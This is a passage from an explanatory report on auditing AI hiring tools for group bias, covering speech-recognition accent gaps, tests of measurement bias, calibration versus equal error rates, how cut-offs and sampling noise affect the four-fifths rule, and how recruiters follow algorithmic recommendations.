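Better speech recognition seems unlikely to solve the problem soon. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of people with different English accents. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream US and Vietnamese English. Because they chose the accent with the most errors in each set, the gaps for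 other accents were smaller.

The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it has grown again with the most recent releases. Some of the latest systems still had gaps of 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech, which is closer to how applicants speak in an interview.

A newer system can also be much worse than an older one. For speakers whose English is influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper on one set of short sentences. Developers often don't look for such failures. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accent diversity at all. An employer therefore can't assume that a feature check is still valid after a vendor updates its speech software, even if the scoring model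 hasn't changed.

Native speakers of other dialects have similar problems. Error rates on speech from the US Pacific Northwest were lowest for white Americans, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano English, according to a research review in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026). Some of these errors involve grammar. In African American English, "she be tired after school" means that she is usually tired after school. If the software writes "she is tired", the transcript no longer shows that this happens regularly.

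Gender can affect how well a system handles a dialect, but the effect varies. The review covers a study in which systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. Ezema and colleagues compared how Whisper transcribed the same phrases spoken by the maths tutors. It dropped more of Black tutors' words than of white tutors' words, but only among tutors who used he/him pronouns. An investigator with enough data should check Black women and Black men separately.

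Speech disabilities are easier to overlook, because few people in any sample of applicants have a particular one. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that the software performed consistently worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, than for a comparison group. They list job interviews among the settings where such errors can do direct harm. Comparing women with men, or Black with White applicants, would not reveal this gap, and a hiring study with one or two affected applicants would have to leave them out, as Booth and colleagues did with the four non-binary students. Testing the speech software separately, on recordings of people with the disability, avoids the need to find them among the applicants.

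### Irrelevant content in the picture

Features taken from video can be affected by things unrelated to the applicant's behaviour, such as lighting, glasses or the wall behind her. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* examines three products, from myInterview, Retorio and HireVue, that infer the Big Five personality traits from applicants' videos or recorded answers. HireVue has since stopped analysing video. The paper cites critics who think that face and emotion recognition tools have no meaningful scientific basis.

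An investigator can test for contamination without settling that argument. She can replace only the background in a recording and run both versions through the software. The applicant's words, voice and expressions are identical in both, so any change in the facial measurements is an error, and so is any resulting change in the score. The test needs no human ratings or large sample, because each applicant is compared only with themselves.

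Such an error becomes bias if the irrelevant content differs between groups. Headscarves are more common in some groups than in others, and richer and poorer applicants may record their answers in different kinds of rooms. To find out whether this matters for a particular product, the investigator would need to repeat the test with the kinds of clothing its applicants wear and the kinds of rooms they record in.

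### Relevance and use

Suppose an investigator runs these checks for a sales job and finds that the software measures pitch equally well for everyone, and that variation in pitch predicts gender with an AUROC of 0.8. She still doesn't know whether to remove this feature. Customers might respond well to a lively voice, which would make it relevant to the job, like strength in the warehouse. Or raters might simply like lively voices, and the feature might have nothing to do with sales. The checks would give the same results in both cases, so she would need evidence about the job, such as whether salespeople with livelier voices sell more.

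She also doesn't know whether the model uses the feature. If a random forest never splits on pitch, removing pitch won't change any applicant's score, however much pitch reveals about them. She has to look at the scores to find out what the model does with the features.

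## What can a check of the predictions reveal?

Once the model has scored a group of people, an investigator can compare each person's predicted score with their ground truth. This comparison is central to *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias*, which Tay, Woo and colleagues published in 2022. To graph it, the investigator can plot each applicant as a point, with ground truth on the horizontal axis and predicted score on the vertical axis, then draw one line through the women's points and another through the men's. Each line shows that group's average predicted score at each level of ground truth.

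If the model is unbiased, the two lines coincide and both groups' points lie equally close to them. In one of the framework's two forms of bias, people with equal ground truth get different scores depending on their group, so the lines separate. In the other, the scores are less accurate for one group, so that group's points scatter more widely around its line.

A model that understates a real difference is biased too. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, studied models of how students learn. When they erased the information that separated two groups of students, the models predicted almost no gap between the groups, although the data had one. Such a model overestimates the students who are behind, on average, so tutoring software that offers help to students with low predicted success would offer them less of it.

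### Four ways to test for the two signs

The most direct test compares the predicted scores of women and men with the same ground truth. The investigator has to repeat the comparison at several levels of ground truth, because the lines relating predicted scores to ground truth for women and men may cross, and a test at the crossing point would find no difference. This takes a lot of people. Splitting the 511 students into six bands of hireability would leave an average of about 32 men and 53 women in each, and the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations. The highest band, which matters most for a shortlist, would probably have far fewer people. Each band would also group people whose ratings are only roughly equal.

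Noise in the ratings can make a perfect model fail this test. Suppose women average 5 for conscientiousness and men average 4, and a third of the variation in ratings within each group is rater error. A man and a woman are both rated 4.5, which is half a point above the men's average and half a point below the women's. On average, a third of each half-point difference is error, so a much larger panel would rate him about 4.33 and her about 4.67. A model that predicted the larger panel's ratings perfectly would score her a third of a point higher, even though the test treats their ground truth as the same. The gender gaps in the 511-student study were much smaller than the one in this example, so the distortion would be smaller too.

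A second approach is to compare whole distributions. The investigator can draw samples of women and men whose ground truth has the same average and spread, and check whether their predicted scores do too. Such samples are hard to assemble, and they may no longer resemble the real applicants. Alternatively, she can keep all the applicants and check whether the gap between the groups is the same in the predictions as in the ground truth. Booth and colleagues did this with the change in standardised score gap. But equal averages don't prove that the model is unbiased, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

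The accuracy gap tests for the second sign, and it doesn't require the groups to have similar ground truth. But a gap can appear even when the model scores both groups the same way, because a correlation also depends on how much ground truth varies within each group. Suppose such a model's scores correlate at 0.43 with ground truth among women. If men's ground truth is only half as spread out, the correlation among men will be about 0.23, which makes the accuracy gap 0.20.

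The accuracy gap also misses a constant penalty on one group, as the example of taking 0.3 off every man's score showed, and a narrowing of one group's scores. If the model moves every man's score a third of the way towards the men's average, the men's order doesn't change, so Spearman's correlation stays the same. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation also stays the same, because it measures each score from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation.

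The last test is to fit the two lines and see whether they differ. The investigator can do this with a single regression:

predicted score = a + b × T + c × G + e × T × G

Here T is ground truth minus its overall average, and G is 1 for women and 0 for men. The number c is the distance between the lines at average ground truth, and e is the difference between their slopes. If both are zero, one line fits everyone. If only c is nonzero, the lines are parallel.

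This method uses everybody's data and doesn't need bands, so it is probably the best of the four for finding separated lines. Noise in the ratings can still affect it, and Tay and colleagues warn that unequal group sizes, averages and ranges can distort the result. It also needs large samples to detect differences in slope. With 317 women and 190 men, the margin of error on e would be about ±0.16 if both scores have a standard deviation of 1. Two groups can also share a line while one has more scatter around it, so the investigator still needs to check accuracy.

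### How crossing lines hide bias

Suppose ground truth has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 for both women and men. The model's predictions follow ground truth more closely for women, with a slope of 0.6 compared with 0.4 for men.

| Ground truth | Average predicted score, women | Average predicted score, men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
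| 6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Both groups average 4.0 in the predictions, so the score gap is zero before and after. If the scatter is also a third smaller for men, the correlation could be 0.6 in both groups, which would make the accuracy gap zero too. Booth and colleagues used these two measures at the prediction stage, and this model would pass both.

Psychometricians call this pattern compensatory bias, because the model underrates strong men and overrates weak men, and the two errors balance out. They don't balance out when an employer hires only from the top. In this example, the women's predicted scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the men's 0.67. If both follow a bell curve and equal numbers apply, a shortlist of the top 10% would include about 14% of the women and 6% of the men.

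An easy safeguard is to compare the standard deviations of the two groups' predicted scores as well as their averages. If one group's predictions are much less spread out than the other's but its ground truth isn't, the investigator should fit the lines.

### Why a model can widen a gap

The students' model widened most of the score gaps, which is surprising because predictions tend to narrow gaps between groups. Uncertain predictions shrink towards the overall average. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes this problem in estimates of poverty from satellite images. If researchers use such estimates to evaluate an aid programme, they will underestimate the difference between places with and without it.

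The narrow range of the students' predicted scores, which Booth and colleagues suspected as a cause, doesn't by itself explain the wider gap between the groups. If every score moved 40% closer to the overall average, the distance between the group averages and the standard deviation would both shrink by 40%, so Cohen's d would stay the same. The gap widens only if the spread of scores within the groups shrinks by a larger percentage than the distance between the group averages.

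A simple model shows when this happens. In the model, the groups have the same spread, and the developer uses least squares, which minimises the average squared error. The standardised gap in ground truth, d, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. R is the correlation between predictions and ground truth within each group.

Suppose first that the model has one feature, which equals ground truth plus random noise. The noise doesn't favour either group, so the groups are still d apart on the feature. But it spreads people out. If the noise has variance v, the feature's standard deviation within a group is √(1 + v), and its correlation with ground truth is 1/√(1 + v). The predictions are just a rescaled version of the feature, so they have the same correlation and the same standardised gap. This means that R = 1/√(1 + v), and

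predicted gap = d / √(1 + v) = R × d

Since R is less than 1, the gap narrows.

Now suppose that the features also reveal everyone's gender with certainty. Least squares then gives each group the correct average, so the averages stay d apart. Within each group, the predictions explain a share R² of the variance in ground truth. Their variance is therefore R² and their standard deviation is R. Dividing the distance between the groups by this standard deviation gives

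predicted gap = d / R

The gap between women and men widens, especially when the model is less accurate. An uncertain model scores people close to the average for their gender, so the difference between women and men accounts for more of the variation in its scores.

For hireability, d was −0.11 and R was about 0.43, so the predicted gap should lie between −0.05 and −0.26. The observed gap was −0.37, with a standard error of about 0.09. That is far from −0.05 but only slightly more than one standard error from −0.26. We would expect roughly this gap if the features revealed gender almost completely and the model made full use of that information. Allowing for rater error makes little difference, since it only moves the end of the range closer to zero from −0.05 to about −0.07.

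This range is only a rough guide, because Booth and colleagues didn't calculate it and their random forest was not a least-squares regression. It fails for extraversion, where d was −0.09 and R was about 0.47. Those values give a range of −0.04 to −0.19, but the observed gap was −0.49.

A contaminated feature could explain a gap that large. Suppose women smile more than equally extraverted men, and the model uses smiling as a sign of extraversion but cannot distinguish women from men. If women score an additional k higher on the feature for reasons unrelated to extraversion, the predicted gap becomes R × (d + k), where a positive gap means women score higher. If k is 0.95, the gap is 0.47 × (0.09 + 0.95), or 0.49. The gap has no upper limit, because k can be any size. The same mechanism could explain the hireability gap, so the size of a gap isn't enough to identify the mechanism that produced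 it.

Neither end of the range from R × d to d / R is clearly the unbiased one. At R × d, women and men with the same ground truth get the same score on average, but among people with the same score, the group with the higher average ground truth still has higher ground truth, by (1 − R²) × d. At d / R, women and men with the same score have the same ground truth on average, but the scores of women and men with the same ground truth differ by (1 − R²) × d. For hireability, (1 − R²) × d is about 0.09 standard deviations. Unless the groups have equal averages or the model is perfect, at least one of the two comparisons will show a difference.

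### Error rates for yes-or-no predictions

Some models only predict whether an applicant is qualified, and an investigator can turn any score into such a prediction by choosing a cut-off. She can then count errors instead of comparing averages. The common measures differ in what they require to be equal between groups:

| Measure | What must be equal |
| --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified people selected (true positive rate) |
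| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified people selected (false positive rate) |
| Equalised odds | Both of these rates |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected people who are qualified |
| Treatment equality | Ratio of wrongly rejected to wrongly selected people |

Sources use some terms differently. Booth and colleagues, for example, use "predictive parity" for a different comparison, between a person's chance of selection under the predictions and their chance under the ground truth.

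*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines a closely related test, equalised odds, which requires that predictions don't depend on group among people with the same true outcome. This also applies to continuous scores. For a hireability score from 1 to 7, women and men with the same ground truth would need to have the same distribution of predicted scores, including the same average and spread. A perfect model always satisfies equalised odds, but it would fail a requirement of equal selection rates if the groups' true outcomes differed.

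Error rates have practical drawbacks in hiring. In the 733-participant study, Booth and colleagues preferred correlations because yes-or-no accuracy helps separate weak applicants from strong ones but is little use for picking the best few. A strict cut-off also leaves few qualified people to count. If only the top 10% of 190 men count as qualified, the true positive rate for men depends on 19 people, and a rate of 0.5 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.22.

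### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A score is *calibrated* if it has the same meaning for every group. If the model gives some applicants a 30% chance of being qualified, 30% of the women among them and 30% of the men should turn out to be qualified. A model generally can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups when the groups have different *base rates*, the share of each group that is qualified.

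The result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a high-risk label that was equally likely to be correct for both groups had to produce some imbalance in error rates.

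A hypothetical hiring system has the same conflict. It selects 60% of the qualified people in each group, and 75% of the people it selects in each group are qualified.

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Selected | 40 | 16 |
| Selected and qualified | 30 | 12 |
| Selected but unqualified | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

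An unqualified woman is four times as likely as an unqualified man to be selected. The employer could equalise these rates by selecting 16 unqualified men instead of 4, but then only 12 of the 28 selected men (43%) would be qualified, compared with 75% of the selected women.

Chouldechova derived the general relationship. If p is the base rate, PPV the share of selected people who are qualified, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, then

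FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

When two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their false positive rates must differ.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. A model can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

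The reason takes only a few lines. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of its qualified members and y the average score of its unqualified members. Then

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

which rearranges to

y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

If half of the women are qualified, y must equal 1 − x. If a fifth of the men are qualified, y must equal (1 − x)/4. Both equations hold for the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means every qualified person gets a score of 1 and every unqualified person gets 0.

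Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. How much this matters therefore depends on the construct. In the 511-student study, equal shares of the women and the men were in the raters' top 10% for hireability. The base rates were equal at that cut-off, so the theorem cannot justify unequal error rates there. For conscientiousness, about 13% of the women and 5% of the men were in the raters' top 10%, so any imperfect model must fail at least one of the conditions.

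Psychologists have standards for both sides of this conflict. Chouldechova notes that they describe a calibrated test as free from *predictive bias*. Tay and colleagues distinguish predictive bias, where a score predicts a later outcome such as graduation less well for some groups, from measurement bias, where people with the same level of a construct get different scores.

An employer sees only the scores, so they can use calibration to decide whether to treat a woman's 5 and a man's 5 alike. A qualified applicant has more reason to care about equal opportunity, which concerns her chance of being selected. An investigator who reports only one of these measures should name it and give the base rates, so that readers can judge whether the algorithm could also have met the other.

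### Recent results from scored interviews

The HireVue assessments studied by Liff and colleagues are a useful contrast to the students' model because gaps were reported for both the human raters and the software. Across 15 competencies, the standardised gaps by gender, age and race averaged −0.02 in the human ratings and −0.01 in the software's scores. Positive and negative gaps cancel in an average, but the software's individual gaps were also small, from −0.14 to 0.06. In samples from four employers, the software's gaps ranged from −0.20 to 0.10.

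The training penalised group differences, which is probably the main reason for these figures. Accuracy may also have helped. In the simple model above, a correlation of 0.66 limits the predicted gap to between 0.66 and 1.5 times the gap in ground truth. With a correlation of 0.43, the upper limit would be 2.3 times.

The true gaps may be somewhat larger than reported. For the main sample, the researchers had no demographic records, so they used software to infer applicants' gender, age and race from video thumbnails. An earlier study put the software's accuracy at 99% for gender, 91% for age and 87% for race. Wrong labels mix the groups. If 13% of the people in each of two equally large groups had the wrong label, the measured gap would be about a quarter smaller than the true one. This would affect the gaps in the raters' scores as much as those in the algorithm's predictions, so the finding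 that the algorithm didn't widen the gaps is more reliable than the estimates of their size.

All the tests in this section rely on the ground truth being correct, but it may not be. In a 2025 study of cognitive ability, Hickman and colleagues trained models on raters' impressions of how intelligent interviewees seemed. The models' scores were more closely related than the raters' own scores to other measures of ability and to relevant outcomes. This can happen because a model learns what many ratings have in common and leaves out some of the error in each. So when a prediction differs from the ground truth, the prediction may be the better measure. Even a widened gap could be a correction, if the raters had understated a real difference. The only way to find out is to compare the predictions and the ratings with another measure, such as a test or later job performance.

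Some studies have no ground truth. *Invisible Filters* used GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, both now well out of date, to score 95 interview transcripts from the UK and 99 from India. If one UK and one Indian applicant were picked at random, GPT-4o would rate the UK applicant as more hireable about 76% of the time (counting ties as half), a standardised gap of roughly 1. After adjusting for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and how confidently people spoke, UK applicants were still 0.44 points ahead on a five-point scale.

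The models may favour Western ways of speaking, as the researchers suggest, but a score gap can't establish this without ratings to compare it with. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The widest gap, 0.83 points, was for telling a clear story about past behaviour, which is probably easier for people with more experience. The UK participants also spoke English as their first language.

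Human raters could score the same 194 transcripts without knowing which country each came from. If their scores showed a much smaller gap than the language models' scores, that would be good evidence of measurement bias. Ideally, there would be one panel from each country, because British raters may prefer the kinds of answers that the models score highly. If the two panels disagreed about the size of the gap, the investigator would have to settle what counts as a good answer before calling either model biased.

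## What can a check of the decisions reveal that the scores do not?

A gap in scores affects candidates only when someone makes a selection. The number of women and men who get through also depends on how many places there are and what recruiters do with the ranking, so a developer can measure every score gap correctly and still not know how many women and men will be shortlisted.

### The same scores at different cut-offs

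This example assumes equal numbers of women and men, whose scores follow bell curves of the same width. The women's average is 0.37 standard deviations higher, as with the predicted hireability scores in the 511-student study. An employer ranks everyone together and selects from the top. The last column uses a gap of 0.25 standard deviations instead.

| Share selected | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Impact ratio | Impact ratio if the gap is 0.25 |
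| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 30.8% | 19.2% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 57.3% | 42.7% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 80.8% | 69.2% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 93.2% | 86.8% | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The applicants and their scores are the same in every row. With a gap of 0.25, an employer who uses the scores to drop the bottom half passes the four-fifths rule, and one who interviews only the top tenth fails it badly. Both could be customers of the same vendor, so a vendor can't truthfully say that its scores meet the rule without naming a cut-off. (New York City's audit rules use the median, which corresponds to the 50% row.)

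The ratio changes because the two curves differ most, in relative terms, in their tails. Let x be a score, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages, and let d be the gap. The number of women with that score for every man with it is the height of one curve divided by the height of the other:

exp(−(x − d/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + d/2)²/2) = exp(d × x)

With d at 0.37, women and men are equally common at the midpoint between their average scores. There are 1.4 women for every man one standard deviation above that point, 2.1 at two standard deviations and 3.0 at three. A strict cut-off selects only people with high scores, where women most outnumber men. A lenient cut-off also includes people with middle scores, where the numbers are about equal, and then those with lower scores, where men are the majority.

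A small gap is therefore enough to break the rule when few applicants get through. The impact ratio falls below 0.8 at a gap of about 0.28 if half of the applicants get through, 0.13 if a tenth do and 0.08 if one in a hundred does. Booth and colleagues say a gap deserves investigation once it reaches 0.2. A gap of 0.15 is below that threshold but still gives an impact ratio of 0.77 for a top-10% shortlist.

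At high acceptance rates, the rule stops working. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and an employer accepts 90% of them. Even if everyone it rejects is a man, 80% of the men and 100% of the women get through. The ratio is exactly 0.8, so this employer cannot break the rule. Yet in the last row of the table, men are almost twice as likely as women to be rejected (13.2% compared with 6.8%). An employer who rejects few people should compare rejection rates as well.

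Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them gives a third result. The difference between women and men is 6.3 percentage points at the 10% cut-off, 14.7 points at 50% and 6.3 points at 90%. By this measure the 50% cut-off is the worst of the three, although its impact ratio is much better than the one at 10%. I don't think either measure is right in general, but comparing two studies requires knowing which one each used.

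*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the cut-off with real applicants. In a field experiment, the researchers advertised three technology jobs in the United States and had a widely used commercial tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. Women's scores averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher than men's. Men were 59% of the people scored, 48.1% of the top quarter and 42.2% of the top tenth. Selecting the top quarter would therefore give an impact ratio of about 0.64 against men, and selecting the top tenth would give about 0.51. Bell curves with the same gap would give higher ratios, 0.73 and 0.64, although sampling error could explain much of the difference.

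Professional recruiters rated the same interviews without seeing the tool's scores, and men made up 62.9% of their top quarter. That is an impact ratio of about 0.85, this time against women. The recruiters' shortlist would pass the four-fifths rule, while the tool's would fail. But the tool's scores better predicted who would have a new job or role a year later, so failing the rule is weak evidence that the tool was more biased than the recruiters.

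The recruiters also gave so many applicants the same high mark that the top 10% and the top 25% were the same people. An employer with room for only 100 of them would need another rule to choose among them, such as taking whoever applied first. If that rule favoured one group, comparing the scores would not show it.

A stricter cut-off doesn't always make the ratio worse. At Jobindex, a Danish job portal, software recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared how often the software recommended women and men from the portal's database. The ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.64 for the full 100 and 0.70 when the list was cut to its highest-ranked candidates, keeping only as many as recruiters went on to contact. The bell-curve model predicts that the ratio would fall. An investigator should therefore calculate the ratio from the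 actual scores, at the employer's cut-off and at a few on either side.

### When average gaps fail to predict the shortlist

The table above converts a score gap into an impact ratio by assuming that scores follow bell curves, but language models often produce scores with a very different shape. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested whether the usual measures of bias in scores predict who gets selected. The study used ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all far weaker than today's best.

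In the first task, each model read a résumé and judged whether the candidate suited one of four jobs. The researchers varied the names to suggest women and men who were White, Black, Asian or Hispanic. They formed pools of eight candidates, one from each group, and selected the one or two with the highest scores. In the second task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared native speakers with learners from ten countries.

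For each model and group, the researchers calculated a measure of bias from the scores. They also calculated the actual gap in selection, as a difference in rates rather than a ratio, and then correlated the two measures.

| Measure of bias in the scores | Correlation with selection gap, résumés | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
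| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The difference in average scores was a good indicator of biased decisions for essays but nearly useless for résumés. Some models had almost no average gap between White men and another group, yet selected the two groups at clearly different rates. Ranking the models by average gap often placed more biased models ahead of less biased ones, so an employer who relied on that ranking could have chosen one of the most biased.

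Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the scores explains this. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical, while most résumé scores were bunched near the top, with a few far below. Those few very low scores can move a group's average a lot, but the candidates who received them were never going to be selected. Small differences among the top candidates decide who gets the job, and they barely affect the average.

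Two groups can have the same average score but be selected at different rates. In an extreme case, nine women score 0.97 and a tenth scores 0.17, while ten men all score 0.89. Both groups average 0.89, but if the employer fills nine places with the highest scorers, women get all of them.

The *rank-biserial correlation* avoids the problem because it doesn't use the distances between scores. Across all possible pairs of one woman and one man, it is the share in which the woman scores higher minus the share in which the man does. In the example, the woman scores higher in 90 of the 100 pairs and the man in the other 10, so the correlation is 0.8. If there are no ties, it equals 2 × AUROC − 1, using the AUROC for predicting who is a woman from the score alone.

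The rank-biserial correlation can also miss gender differences in selection, because it counts pairs at the bottom of the ranking as much as pairs at the top. In the earlier example of crossing lines, each gender would win half of the pairs, so the correlation would be zero, although women would be more than twice as likely as men to make a top-10% shortlist. The measure probably did well in the résumé task partly because the pools had only eight people, which makes selection much like a series of pairwise comparisons. With thousands of applicants and a few places, the only good way to check for such differences is to make the selection and count how many men and women are chosen.

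### How much of the ratio is luck?

Counting has its own weakness because shortlists are small, so chance alone can produce a large imbalance. Suppose an employer has 262 female and 262 male applicants and picks 52 at random. The selection is unbiased, but the expected impact ratio is only about 0.82, because the shortlist will rarely have exactly 26 women and 26 men, and an imbalance in either direction pulls the ratio below 1. A split of 29 to 23 is enough to fail the four-fifths rule, since 23/29 is 0.79, and nearly half of random shortlists would be at least that uneven.

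A system that should fail the four-fifths rule can also pass it. If its true impact ratio is 0.70, a sample of this size will show a ratio of 0.8 or more about a quarter of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* also found, for a range of passing rates, that the rule misses many cases of real discrimination and often flags practices that don't discriminate. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* gives a model for calculating the exact probability of each error when the number of places is fixed in advance, as it is here.

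Ten times as many applicants and places would mostly solve the problem, because fewer than 1% of random draws would then fall below 0.8.

The hireability result in the 511-student study comes from a small shortlist, with roughly 15 of 190 men and 36 of 317 women. To put a margin of error on it, divide the men's rate by the women's, so that a result above 1 would mean that men did better. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

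√(1/15 − 1/190 + 1/36 − 1/317) ≈ 0.29

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.2. The students' data are therefore compatible with a system that selects women at more than twice the rate of men and with one that slightly favours men.

The score gap gives a more precise estimate because it uses all 507 people instead of the 51 at the top. The gap is 0.37, with a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.55. If the scores follow bell curves, that interval corresponds to impact ratios between roughly 0.4 and 0.7 at a 10% cut-off. This suggests the system would probably break the four-fifths rule with a larger group of similar students. However, the conversion to impact ratios relies on the bell-curve assumption, which failed badly for the résumé scores above. An investigator with few applicants could plot the scores first, and rely on the gap only if they roughly follow bell curves near the cut-off.

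Noise also makes it risky to compare impact ratios across constructs. The students' predicted scores for openness had a gap of 0.39, almost the same as the gap for hireability, but the impact ratio was 0.32 for openness and 0.70 for hireability. If the scores followed bell curves, both ratios would be about 0.5. Chance could account for much of the difference between each ratio and 0.5, and the shape of the score distributions may account for the rest.

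In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim give the example of two firms that each hire 30% of their male applicants and 20% of their female applicants, so both have an impact ratio of 0.67. The first firm has 100 applicants of each gender, and the second has 10. If the second firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still be 0.67, but against men.

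They recommend looking at statistical significance as well as the size of the ratio, for example with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a disparity at least as large as the one observed if selection had nothing to do with gender. This is good advice, although even the first firm's result is not strong evidence, since chance alone would produce one like it more than a tenth of the time. In very large samples, even a small disparity can be statistically significant. With 30,000 women, 30,000 men and a 10% selection rate, a ratio of 0.95 would be significant, though few people would call it a serious disparity.

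Pooling several jobs to make up for small numbers can create a disparity that doesn't exist in any of them, or hide one that does. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for one job, and the employer selects half of each group. For another job, 20 men and 80 women apply, and the employer selects a tenth of each group. The impact ratio is 1.0 for each job. Across both jobs, however, the employer selects 42 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.43. It is safer to compare women with men within each job and then average the results.

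### What recruiters do with the scores

So far we have assumed that the algorithm selects the candidates, but often a recruiter sees its scores or recommendations and then decides. The resulting shortlist may be either more equal or less equal across groups than the algorithm's ranking.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people follow biased recommendations. They gave 528 online participants in the United States four minutes to choose three of five résumés for a job. Names and club memberships suggested that two of the candidates were White and that two others were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. All candidates were men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant therefore picked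 two candidates from one group and one from the other.

The recommendations came from a simulated algorithm. In the moderate condition, it favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had done in a résumé-ranking test, or favoured the other group to the same degree. In the severe condition, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager:

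| Recommendations | Trials in which most of those chosen were White | Implied impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderate, favouring White candidates | 75% | 0.71 |
| Severe, favouring White candidates | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderate, favouring the other group | 25% | 0.71 |
| Severe, favouring the other group | 9% | 0.57 |

The last column follows from the design. If 90% of trials have a White majority, participants choose an average of 1.9 of the two White candidates and 1.1 of the other two. The selection rates are therefore 95% and 55%, a ratio of 0.58.

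Participants who showed no preference when choosing on their own adopted the algorithm's preference, whichever group it favoured. When the algorithm was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. A low opinion of the algorithm did little to reduce its influence. When it recommended only candidates who weren't White, even participants who called its advice poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than they were without advice.

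An audit of the severe algorithm's output would find an impact ratio of zero, since it recommended nobody from one group. The participants' shortlists were less extreme, mostly because the task made them choose a third person. Someone who accepted both recommendations every time would have produced a ratio of 0.50, close to the actual 0.58.

These figures are probably close to an upper limit. Because the candidates were about equally good, the recommendation was often the only reason to prefer one to another. The participants also had little time, and most had little or no hiring experience.

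Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found much weaker compliance among professionals. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and paid them according to how well the applicants they chose had done in a real task. For the human resources staff, the task was adding up numbers. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, after seeing details such as age, education, gender and an interview score.

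The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One had no algorithm, one saw grades from a "fair" model that didn't use gender or nationality, and one saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the model's grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair and generic models equally often, despite the warning. Even this limited reliance on the models changed which gender they favoured. They somewhat favoured women without an algorithm, but this preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men with the generic model.

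An algorithm can do harm even when recruiters rarely follow its recommendations. If their own preferences are weak or cancel out, a slight but consistent influence from the algorithm can determine which group is favored. Decisions can also be biased when the algorithm is fair. The fair model ignored nationality, but the professionals' bias on nationality remained.

### Recruiters in real hiring

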